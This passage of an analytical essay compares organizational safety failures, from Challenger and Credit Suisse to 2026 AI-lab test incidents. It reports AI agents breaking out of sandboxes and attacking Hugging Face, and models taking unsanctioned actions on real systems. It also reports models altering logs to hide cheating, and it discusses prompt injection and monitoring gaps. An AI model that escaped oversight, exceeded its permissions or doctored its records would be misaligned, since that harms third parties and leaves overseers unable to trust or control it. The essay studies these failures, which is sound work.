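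These tests are also harder to call careless, at least in July. Live access was deliberate and normal in the industry, so Anthropic was not breaking its own rule. By the end of August, however, it was monitoring other tests as they ran and blocking dangerous actions, and it could have extended that precaution to these.

### Learning from OpenAI, and how far it went

Anthropic clearly learned from OpenAI's accident, since it searched its own records within days. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. Their teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The extra security staff did not prevent the false tip in July.

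But Anthropic first drew too narrow a lesson. Of the 20 visa applications, 19 came in August, after the company had disclosed publicly that its tests had reached real systems and while it was concentrating on cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the live monitor it announced on August 31 blocks a model that tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. A form sent from a test that was supposed to be online fits neither description. The break-ins may have distracted Anthropic from milder problems, much as happened in the disasters Turner studied.

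Anthropic's view of the models also proved too optimistic. In September, it wrote that the misaligned behavior in the break-ins was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, when nobody had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, it reported that Claude had exploited software flaws to run commands on outside servers during ordinary tasks. Those cases were much milder, and Anthropic found them itself, but they weaken the claim that the problem was confined to hacking exercises.

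The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar gap. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI said it had found no resulting harm. Live internet access had been standard in its cybersecurity tests, but AISI has since ended the practice.

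AISI's rate was 21%, while Anthropic's July search found break-ins in only six of 141,006 runs. However, AISI also counted actions less serious than break-ins. Every AISI run had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total included every run that might have had it. Anthropic's low rate is therefore weak evidence that its models behave well when they can reach the internet.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all employ experts in AI risk, and all three let models affect real systems during tests in 2026. All three probably assumed that a test is separate from the real world and so needs less supervision than a product. But the models reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of the sandbox, Irregular's environment was online by mistake, and AISI had connected its test on purpose. A stronger sandbox would have helped mainly at OpenAI. Monitoring the models once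 they were online could have limited the damage in all three cases.

### Turning off the internet

In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of controlling its agents, as Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported. It also ended the testing process that had produced the false tip. After the summer's break-ins, it had responded more narrowly, pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halting its own.

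The decision is a good example of stop authority. Anthropic halted a large class of useful tests after incidents that it considered minor, while NASA kept flying after much clearer warnings. Anthropic also put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to reconnect the tests, though it will decide for itself when the proof is good enough.

The suspension makes Anthropic's testing worse in some ways. Without the live web, Anthropic can't run search benchmarks in the standard way or compare the results with other companies' scores. It may also miss behavior that appears only online, so customers who connect Claude to the web could be the first to see it. Tests of form-filling should suffer less, because a model can be tested on a saved copy of a page that sends nothing to anyone.

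### Self-reporting as evidence

Anthropic's disclosures are a good sign in several ways. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, so the company could probably have kept quiet. It searched old records for minor incidents, notified the agencies and said it would keep reporting what it found. High-reliability organizations study near misses in much the same way.

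Searching its records thoroughly was responsible of Anthropic, but it should have noticed the problems much sooner. It took about seven months to find the January break-in and more than four to find the visa application from May. The review began in July and was still finding new problems in September, which suggests that Anthropic did not know what its models were doing at the time, according to Sizov (2026) in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by TechCrunch.

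Outsiders also learn mainly about the problems that a company chooses to look for. The October report includes one partial exception, in which the operator of a link-shortening service independently told Anthropic about Claude's use of it, although staff had already seen the behavior. Most website owners cannot tell that a strange form submission came from an AI company's test.

This makes the number of disclosed incidents a poor way to compare companies. Suppose one company has 20 incidents and finds 80% of them, while another has 60 and finds 10%. The first will report 16 and the second 6, so the more dangerous company will look safer. How long a company takes to notice an incident is more informative, but this can be measured only for incidents that someone eventually finds.

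The White House's reporting rule could make the comparison worse. As the task force announced it, the rule requires companies to disclose incidents but not to search for them, so a company can reduce what it has to report by searching less. Regulators could remove that incentive by requiring regular searches and letting an outside investigator check a random sample of the records.

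## What the cases share and which explanations fit

The organizations in these cases all had skilled staff and went ahead without a precaution they knew about. The table compares them on seven points and marks a point as unknown if neither the organization nor an investigator has made the information public.

| Case | Source of pressure | Clear owner? | Did safety, risk or security staff take part? | Earlier warnings | Who found the failure | Who could have stopped it | Precaution in use elsewhere? |
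|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Launch schedule | Yes | Engineers did, and objected | Burned seals from 1981 | Engineers, before the loss | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | Yes, for other faults |
| Credit Suisse | Fear of losing a client | No | Yes | Breached limits for months | Its own staff, before the loss | Business heads and senior risk officers | Yes |
| McKinsey's Lilli | Wish for a quick, safe alternative to ChatGPT | Unknown | Yes, at the start | None known | CodeWall | Lilli's team, for some faults | Yes |
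| BCG's and Bain's platforms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known | CodeWall | Unknown | Yes |
| Amazon's Cost Explorer | Push to use AI tools | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The engineer using Kiro | Yes, according to anonymous employees |
| OpenAI's tests | Release dates, according to two employees | Partly | Yes | Yes, for months | Hugging Face | Executives and incident leaders | Yes |
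| Anthropic's tests | Unknown | Apparently not, for the break-ins | Unknown | OpenAI's attack, for the later cases | Mostly Anthropic, often months later | Anthropic | Yes for the break-ins, partly for the web tests |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a deployment counts as careless only if the organization used the precaution elsewhere. The column on staff is more informative. In every case where we know whether people responsible for safety, risk or security took part, they did, so the explanation that experts were simply shut out doesn't fit those cases.

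The most useful difference between the cases is whether anyone knew about a problem beforehand. Staff at NASA, Credit Suisse and OpenAI did, and the work continued. Nothing public suggests that anyone at the three consultancies did. The two groups probably need different explanations, because continuing despite a warning is a decision, unlike failing to notice a problem.

### Getting used to a danger

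Normalization of deviance explains how people can stop treating a warning as a warning. It fits *Challenger* best, because years of NASA and Thiokol documents show that once damage had appeared, they raised the amount they accepted. It fits the consultancies' platforms worst, because people can't get used to a gap they haven't noticed.

Normalization is harder to tell from ordinary learning, in which an organization relaxes a rule because it was too strict. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at what prompts each change. Changes should follow new safety information if the organization is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing a danger. They propose this test for AI laboratories' published policies, but the direction of a change is informative in older cases too. Credit Suisse, for example, raised its exposure limit for Archegos just as it lowered the client's credit rating.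 Amazon's retail division added reviews after its outages, which looks more like learning.

The test cannot distinguish normalization from a deliberate gamble, because an amoral calculator would also relax the rules when competition increased. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what people believed at the time. At NASA, for instance, the official who waived the backup rule remembered the boosters as one of the program's least worrying parts.

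*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length a 2025 essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger argues that companies treat model output as reliable even though models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies, in Rehberger's words, "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". They then let models take more consequential actions and sometimes drop human checks.

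One reply is that accepting a small, known risk can be reasonable. Suppose an AI agent saves $20 of staff time on every task and makes a $1,000 mistake once in 1,000 tasks. Mistakes cost an average of $1 per task, so paying someone $5 to check each task would waste money. AI companies can also collect far more evidence than NASA could. After 100,000 tasks without a serious mistake, a company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, whereas 24 safe Shuttle flights could rule out only failure rates above about 12%. OpenAI defends its original sandbox similarly, writing that the controls "balanced security and utility" given how it understood the threat at the time.

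The calculation works only if future tasks resemble past ones, and attackers can make sure they don't. A rubber seal doesn't become more likely to fail as more people learn of its weakness, but a prompt injection that works once can spread to thousands of attackers within days, so a year without incidents may mean only that few people had tried. The reply therefore applies better to an agent's ordinary mistakes than to attacks.

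The events of 2026 only partly support Rehberger's argument. None of the failures in the table is known to have started with a prompt injection by an outsider. OpenAI's comes closest, because messages between its agents, which the company lists among the causes, drew other agents away from their assigned goals. Rehberger's broader claim is that companies rely on a model to behave because it usually has. That fits Anthropic's web tests well, since Anthropic gave a model a list of forbidden actions and trusted it with everything else.

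### A gamble that pays the organization

The best evidence of a knowing trade-off concerns OpenAI. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new safeguards followed. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carried its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

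The report also quotes employees and outside researchers who saw a wider pattern of neglecting security. Some researchers had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal communications and said the company at first disregarded them. According to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and acts immediately on outside reports of flaws.

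The emails show that executives heard a warning and gave the schedule as their reason for carrying on, but not that they thought an attack was likely. Someone who regarded monitoring as a useful extra rather than protection against a real danger could have sent the same reply. The full messages might settle this if they include an estimate of the danger or of the time or money monitoring would have taken. The deadline may also have had less effect on the test that went wrong, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove most of the attack.

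McKinsey fits worst, since it fixed Lilli's endpoints so quickly that leaving them open can't have saved it much. Credit Suisse fits half of the explanation, because its staff knew about the risk but the gamble was bad even for the bank.

A company is most likely to profit from a gamble when other people would bear most of the damage. Suppose a company can gain $10 million by shipping an AI system early, but doing so adds a 5% chance of a breach that would cost the company $40 million and other people $300 million. The company's expected cost is 5% of $40 million, or $2 million, so it expects to come out $8 million ahead. The expected cost to others is $15 million, which makes the combined result an expected loss of $7 million. Managers can choose to ship early even with perfect information and no self-deception.

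Now suppose a precaution costing $3 million would cut the chance of a breach from 5% to 1%. The table shows the company's expected result in millions of dollars. Full liability means the company pays for all the harm it causes.

| Choice | No liability to others | Full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Ship early without the precaution | +8.0 | −7.0 |
| Ship early with the precaution | +6.6 | +3.6 |

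Without liability, the company does best by shipping early and skipping the precaution. Full liability makes the precaution worth paying for, but shipping early is still the best choice, so liability needn't slow the company down. Partial liability would be enough here, since the precaution becomes worthwhile once the company expects to pay about 12% of other people's losses. If no such precaution existed, the company would prefer to wait only if it expected to pay more than 53% of those losses.

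Small fines would change little. A 5% chance of paying $400,000, a possible total for the penalties in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, adds just $20,000 to the company's expected costs. Liability also has less effect if victims can't trace a breach to the company or if the company can't afford to pay. And the example leaves out any benefit customers get from an early launch, which could make shipping early worthwhile for everyone.

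Liability is weaker against normalization because its effect depends on how likely managers think a breach is. If the company faced no liability and skipped the precaution, it would ship early unless its managers thought the chance of a breach was above 25%. Full liability lowers that threshold to about 3%. But managers who have come to believe that the chance is 0.1% would ship either way. Liability would help only if they had someone check that belief because the possible bill was so large.

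The example also shows why a missing login is hard to explain as a calculated choice. Any precaution that cuts the chance of a breach from 5% to 1% saves the company $1.6 million of its own expected losses. A login costs far less than that, so a company weighing costs against losses would have added one even without the threat of a lawsuit.

### Nobody's job to stop it

When responsibility is spread across several parties, a deployment can be careless without anyone making a bad decision. Anthropic's four break-ins fit this explanation best, because Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests may each have left the internet connection for the other to handle.

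*Challenger* is the worst fit. NASA knew who managed the boosters and had people with ample authority to stop the launch, but Thiokol's objections didn't reach all of them.

OpenAI falls in between. According to 杨, employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. OpenAI also had an internal Safety Advisory Group to advise its leaders and a board committee to oversee safety and security. But after the attack it had to "clarify decision rights" over pausing a test, isolating a system and telling affected outsiders. A company can evidently make clear who is responsible for security in general and still leave its on-call staff unsure who decides what to do about a misbehaving model.

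A company can check for diffuse ownership before anything goes wrong by asking several employees, separately, who could switch off a particular AI system that night. If they name different people, or nobody, diffuse ownership is a plausible cause of any later failure. If they all name the same person, and that person had received the warnings, a gamble or normalization becomes a more likely explanation.

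### Experts in something else

An organization can also have excellent experts whose training leads them to focus on the wrong danger. OpenAI fits this explanation best. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue because it involved a break-in to a platform. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

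OpenAI's repairs in early July would have been a sound response to a human hacker, but they didn't change what the model had learned in training. An alignment researcher who saw the message board might have worried more about the model than about the server.

McKinsey's Lilli is a weaker example. The testing McKinsey describes concerned the quality of answers, but the firm also had a security squad, so it had at least some of the relevant skill.

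The worst fit is Credit Suisse, whose analysts had the right knowledge and too little power to use it.

Researchers could test this explanation by showing security staff and alignment researchers at other companies the evidence that OpenAI's staff had on June 27, without the outcome, and asking each group whether to stop OpenAI's test. If the alignment researchers mostly stopped it and the security staff mostly let it run, OpenAI probably had the wrong people on call. If both groups let it run, the decision was probably more reasonable than it looks now. If both stopped it, pressure or habit inside OpenAI would be a better explanation than the staff's training.

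### Ordinary insecurity, seen afterward

The most mundane explanation is that this carelessness isn't specific to AI or to experts. Large organizations run thousands of systems, some are always insecure, and people write reports about the few that fail. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* (2015), published seven years before ChatGPT, argues from personal experience that software companies commonly overlook potential problems and tolerate poor practices.

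BCG's and Bain's platforms fit this explanation best, because the flaws were familiar and CodeWall's agent had many systems to choose from. OpenAI fits worst, because the two employees' emails reached an executive before the event, though hindsight can make their warnings look clearer than they were.

Because of how the cases were selected, some of the features they share are almost useless as evidence of what causes careless deployment. Five rows of the table list a known source of pressure, but if 90% of all projects face some kind of pressure, five randomly chosen projects would all face it 59% of the time. The comparison would be stronger evidence if it included similar projects that kept their precautions under similar pressure.

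Hindsight also makes chance details look like causes. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends. Three random dates would all fall on weekends about once in 43 times. Thin weekend staffing may have contributed, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did. Anyone searching the timeline could have checked for dozens of other patterns, so finding one coincidence of this size is unsurprising.

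A decision can also look foolish only because accounts of it leave out similar alerts that proved harmless. Suppose one in 100 alerts like the one on June 27 leads to a serious incident. On-call staff who stop the test every time will do so unnecessarily 99 times out of 100, but that policy is still right if an incident costs more than 100 times as much as a pause. If a pause costs $50,000, the policy is justified when an incident would cost more than $5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how bad the June 27 decision was without knowing how many similar alerts the company had received.

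Anthropic has published a small part of the missing evidence. It searched records of its recent internal tests and found that staff had made various mistakes in setting up sandboxes, which its models had used. None of these mistakes led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Such lapses are therefore more common than the accidents suggest, and most may do no harm. If laboratories published how many they find, outsiders could estimate how often a lapse leads to an incident.

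杨 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their most powerful AI systems left a test environment and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge. A fault peculiar to OpenAI is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. These cases don't show whether the companies share a careless habit or an unusually difficult problem. Distinguishing between the two would require finding laboratories that ran similar tests on similar models and kept the models contained.

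### Where the cases differ

Nearly all the AI failures involved internal tools or tests. Amazon was selling Kiro, but its own engineers were using it. Bain's Pyxis may have served some clients as well as staff. At the two laboratories, products had better protection than tests. OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. In early trials on records of the attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that Anthropic's models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in its released products.

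Part of this gap comes from the need to measure a model's full abilities, but two of the explanations also fit. An internal tool can grow without the named owner and launch review that a product usually has. A company also loses customers when its product fails, whereas a test that goes wrong may mainly hurt a stranger.

The source of the danger also varies. An outsider found the open endpoints at the consultancies. Until someone finds such a gap, it causes no trouble that would alert its owner. At Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, the organization's own agents caused the damage. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, and Anthropic took months to find most of its cases, even though this kind of damage should be easier to catch because the organization runs the agents and keeps records of what they do.

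Records are also less dependable when agents can change them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating, though they wrote about this openly in their reasoning. Anthropic saw no attempt to conceal evidence and no cooperation between agents in its four break-ins. Monitoring adequate for Anthropic's cases might therefore have missed part of what happened at OpenAI.

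Some of the harm was easy to reverse. Amazon restored Cost Explorer within hours, and the false tip in Philadelphia went to spam. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but OpenAI's agents had also downloaded four private collections of its code, and that could not be undone. Credit Suisse's financial losses and the deaths of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* crews were permanent.

An organization can reasonably tolerate more failures when they are reversible, because each one does little damage and may teach it something. That is the best defense of letting an agent work on a cost-tracking tool without a second approval. But people have to judge whether harm is reversible before they know how far it will spread. On June 27, the activity OpenAI's staff could see was inside their own network, where they could rebuild whatever the agents damaged, but two weeks later the agents were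 inside Hugging Face.

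## What the cases predict about frontier laboratories

No frontier laboratory has had an accident on the scale of *Challenger*, so any claim that one is heading for such an accident is a forecast. Barkett and colleagues made that forecast in September 2026, arguing that the organizational causes of past disasters are already present at AI companies. Their argument and the cases above lead to more specific predictions, some of which already look doubtful.

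### Four mechanisms at once

Barkett and colleagues trace production pressure at the laboratories to commercial competition and to the rivalry between the United States and China. False assurance comes from benchmark scores and the record of earlier models. Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even though that model is more capable. Structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives.

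Weak oversight is perhaps the furthest along of the four problems at frontier laboratories. Laboratories write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees did for the 737 MAX. Outsiders would struggle to take over this work, because people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them.

A different mechanism stood out in each historical case, whereas AI laboratories show all four at once. The laboratories are also young, so they have few settled standards to depart from, and whatever most of them do tends to become the standard.

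Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers resign and companies rewrite their policies when standards are slipping, but they also do so when a company is learning under difficult conditions. Warning signs are also harder to recognize in AI. Engineers could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away, but experts may disagree about whether a model's odd behavior is a warning.

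The comparison cases are all disasters, which further limits what we can infer about a laboratory's risk from its resemblance to them. Suppose 90% of organizations that go on to have a disaster show all four mechanisms, but so do 80% of those that don't. Finding all four in a laboratory would then raise its estimated chance of disaster from 10% to only about 11%.

### Predictions that could fail

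The table gives four predictions suggested by the cases and the evidence that would count against each.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Lapses cluster in internal research systems more than in products | An equally thorough search finds as many lapses in products, for the same amount of use |
| Somebody inside sees an early sign | A full search of messages and alerts finds no warning before most serious incidents |
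| Known safeguards are missing where work is fastest | Slow projects have just as many gaps |
| Companies loosen their commitments after competitors' moves | Most revisions follow safety findings, and they tighten the rules as often as they loosen them |

The evidence so far best supports the prediction about internal systems. Since May 2025, Anthropic has released models with filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. This was careless deployment because Anthropic was using the same precaution on its products.

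Anthropic later used an AI model to search the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Its staff read all 62 of the flagged conversations that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate safety tests, and 30 of the roughly 378 that came from the safety tests. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to about 9% of the 378 could have been harmful, at 95% confidence. The result is therefore reassuring about the 62 but less so about the rest.

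New kinds of failure should appear in a laboratory's internal systems even if it protects all its systems equally well, because laboratories usually try new models on their own staff first. Laboratories can also search their own test records more easily than they can study what customers do, so internal lapses are easier to find. A fair comparison would need the rate of lapses in both internal and customer use, and no laboratory has published such a comparison.

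The prediction about early signs fits OpenAI, whose staff saw its agents misbehaving weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It doesn't fit Anthropic's missing filters, because for eleven months nobody is known to have noticed that they were missing, and with logging off there was little to notice. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still missing, did not cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

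This prediction is also too easy to confirm. If employees have recorded 100 concerns, and each has a 2% chance of resembling a later incident by coincidence, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Investigators should therefore count only written warnings that named the missing safeguard before the incident. The emails in which two OpenAI employees complained about poor monitoring of tests would count.

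The cases provide weaker evidence that safeguards are missing where work is fastest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A team with a fixed amount of computing power can therefore run about a sixth fewer tests if it adds monitoring, which gave OpenAI a reason to limit it. But the work that OpenAI did monitor, including many of its most advanced training runs, was presumably under plenty of pressure too. Anthropic's contractor platforms went without filters for most of a year, which looks more like neglect than haste. The cases better support the prediction that safeguards will be missing wherever nobody has the job of extending them.

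### Why companies rewrite their safety policies

Barkett and colleagues propose testing whether a company's policy changes follow safety findings or competition. They predict that a company that is learning will refine or strengthen its danger thresholds, while one where deviance is becoming normal will make its policy wording more permissive and entrench clauses that allow for competition.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The company promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed. It also promised to announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

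OpenAI attributed the revision as a whole to its own testing, advice from outside experts and lessons from the field. Some changes made the framework stricter; for example, OpenAI would now publish separate reports on its safeguards. But the framework no longer covered the risk of AI persuasion, which OpenAI left to other policies. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the competitor clause, and The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The clause matches what normalization predicts, though its conditions would limit the damage if OpenAI kept to them.

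Anthropic's revision of February 24, 2026, is a clearer example of loosening. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version dropped that unilateral commitment. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

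Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had more to do with safety. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and one company probably couldn't achieve some of the strongest protections alone. The inconclusive tests were new safety information, but they would normally justify more caution. Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards when results were ambiguous, but it worried that such results would not persuade other companies or governments to act.

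Anthropic's main argument is that a careful company could make the world less safe by stopping alone, because less careful companies would then set the pace. Whether this is right depends on how much risk those companies would add. Suppose a careful laboratory adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If it paused and competitors took over its customers and staff, the total risk would rise if they added 0.6 points but fall if they added only 0.2. Nobody has measured this effect. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

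Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if all of them have strong ones. Both conditions will be hard to meet while several companies have similarly capable models. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

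According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word. The company had always said it would revise the policy, but a promise to pause is of little use if the company can withdraw it when competition makes pausing expensive.

A smaller change in May 2026 looks more like what happened at NASA. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. The revised threshold covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Three months later, Anthropic reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic (2026) said the change was meant to track the danger better, and it may. But the company moved the limit as its models were approaching it, so it should explain in detail what it had learned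 about the danger.

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 fits the learning explanation best, because the two main reasons the company gave were both safety information. They were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

However, a pause after a public disaster is weak evidence of lasting change. NASA grounded the Shuttle for more than two years after *Challenger* and still lost *Columbia*. OpenAI's pause was also narrower than some critics thought its own policy required. Fortune reported that the company had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, it continued some Astra training under new controls, and it decided for itself whether those controls were good enough. In October, the radio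 station KOGO reported that OpenAI had delayed a release over safety concerns (*OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*, 2026), which is some evidence that the caution lasted beyond the summer.

Dates alone can't show whether a laboratory revised its safety rules in response to competitors, because competitive events are so common in AI. If rivals make an important move every two weeks on average, at random times, the chance of at least one in the 30 days before any revision is 1 − e^(−30/14), or about 88%. Most revisions would therefore follow a rival's move even if the two were unrelated. Researchers would do better to judge whether each change loosens or tightens the rules without knowing its date or the company's explanation, and only then compare it with events. They should also include minor revisions, such as one Anthropic made in 2024. After completing a set of tests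 three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

### Staff who object in public

Employees of AI laboratories discuss the danger more openly than those at NASA and Credit Suisse did. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and cofounders of Anthropic.

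Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he gave up equity to leave, which makes a financial motive unlikely. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with the warning and wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Anthropic itself had not responded when The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

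David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more informative about how organizations decide. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches and argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

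Robinson criticized OpenAI's method as well as its haste. OpenAI releases a product, watches for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". Robinson added that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI could reply that some problems appear only in use, so small early failures may prevent large later ones, but that defense depends on the failures staying small.

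Open disagreement is an advantage. When Thiokol's managers announced their decision to launch *Challenger*, none of their engineers spoke up on the call. But an employee who can talk to newspapers may still be unable to stop a test. Each resignation also removes someone who might have objected next time, as departures did at Credit Suisse.

The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of safety, whether it is high or low. A more useful measure would be how often objections change decisions. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections, answer them in writing and refer them to someone outside the chain of managers who want to release the product. Anthropic already gives its board quarterly updates on reports that it may have broken its safety policy. If laboratories published how many objections they received and how many led to a delay, outsiders could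 tell whether dissent had any effect.

### What published risk reports add

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It disclosed the missing bioweapon filters when no harm was known to have resulted, whereas Credit Suisse published its account of Archegos only after losing $5.5 billion. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi credits the company for this candor, provided it isn't omitting the worst problems.

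The public version of a risk report can still omit important uncertainty. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

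The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic's policy calls for much stronger protections when the rate of progress doubles. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

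The public wording left out a doubt that the fuller, private version contained, just as the one-page NASA summary left out the effect of cold. But Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish its disagreement, so the doubt became public within three months.

METR's access has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, since publishing the methods could speed up the race METR worries about, but the redactions also mean that readers must trust METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a separate, lighter review but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's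 Risk Report* (2026).

### Could a laboratory become highly reliable?

Researchers who study high-reliability organizations would object that these predictions need not come true, since aircraft carriers and power grids have few accidents despite similar pressures. AI laboratories share some features with those organizations, including staff who worry about failure and the money for spare capacity.

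OpenAI responded well when its staff, while trying out a model built for long tasks, saw failures that the company's tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI published its account of this, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), on July 20, the day its investigators concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

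OpenAI handled the two problems so differently that neither its general culture nor a shortage of experts can fully explain the failure. One likely difference is that people were using the long-task model in their own work and could see what it did, while hundreds of agents ran the hacking tests with no monitor reading their reasoning. If that difference explains the failure, more monitoring would help more than a new statement of values.

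Dietterich writes that high-reliability organizations, besides letting anyone halt operations, send reports of strange events to everyone instead of up a fixed path, so that someone with the right expertise might see them. If OpenAI had done this, an alignment researcher might have read about the agents' message board in June. The drawback is a large number of reports, most of them unimportant, so a laboratory would need people whose main job is to read them.

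Laboratories would also have to change how they decide whether to release a model. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a model advance from one stage of release to the next only when there is positive evidence that it is safe, and that the people who can halt it be independent of those who want to ship it. They also recommend that before each release, teams imagine it has failed and work out which decisions led to the failure.

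The comparison with aircraft carriers and power grids is weakest on the pace of technological change. Carrier and grid staff work with fairly stable technology, so they can practice the same emergency for years. Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, according to AP (2026). A three-week safety review takes up 12% of a six-month development cycle but 23% of a three-month one. Unless reviews get faster too, the pressure to cut them will grow even if attitudes to safety don't change. AI can speed up some of the checking, but a laboratory then depends on AI models to evaluate the systems it is developing.

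Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy AI where the organization around it can't achieve high reliability. For laboratories, this would mean delaying some tests, including those meant to measure danger, until monitoring was in place.

### State laws and audits

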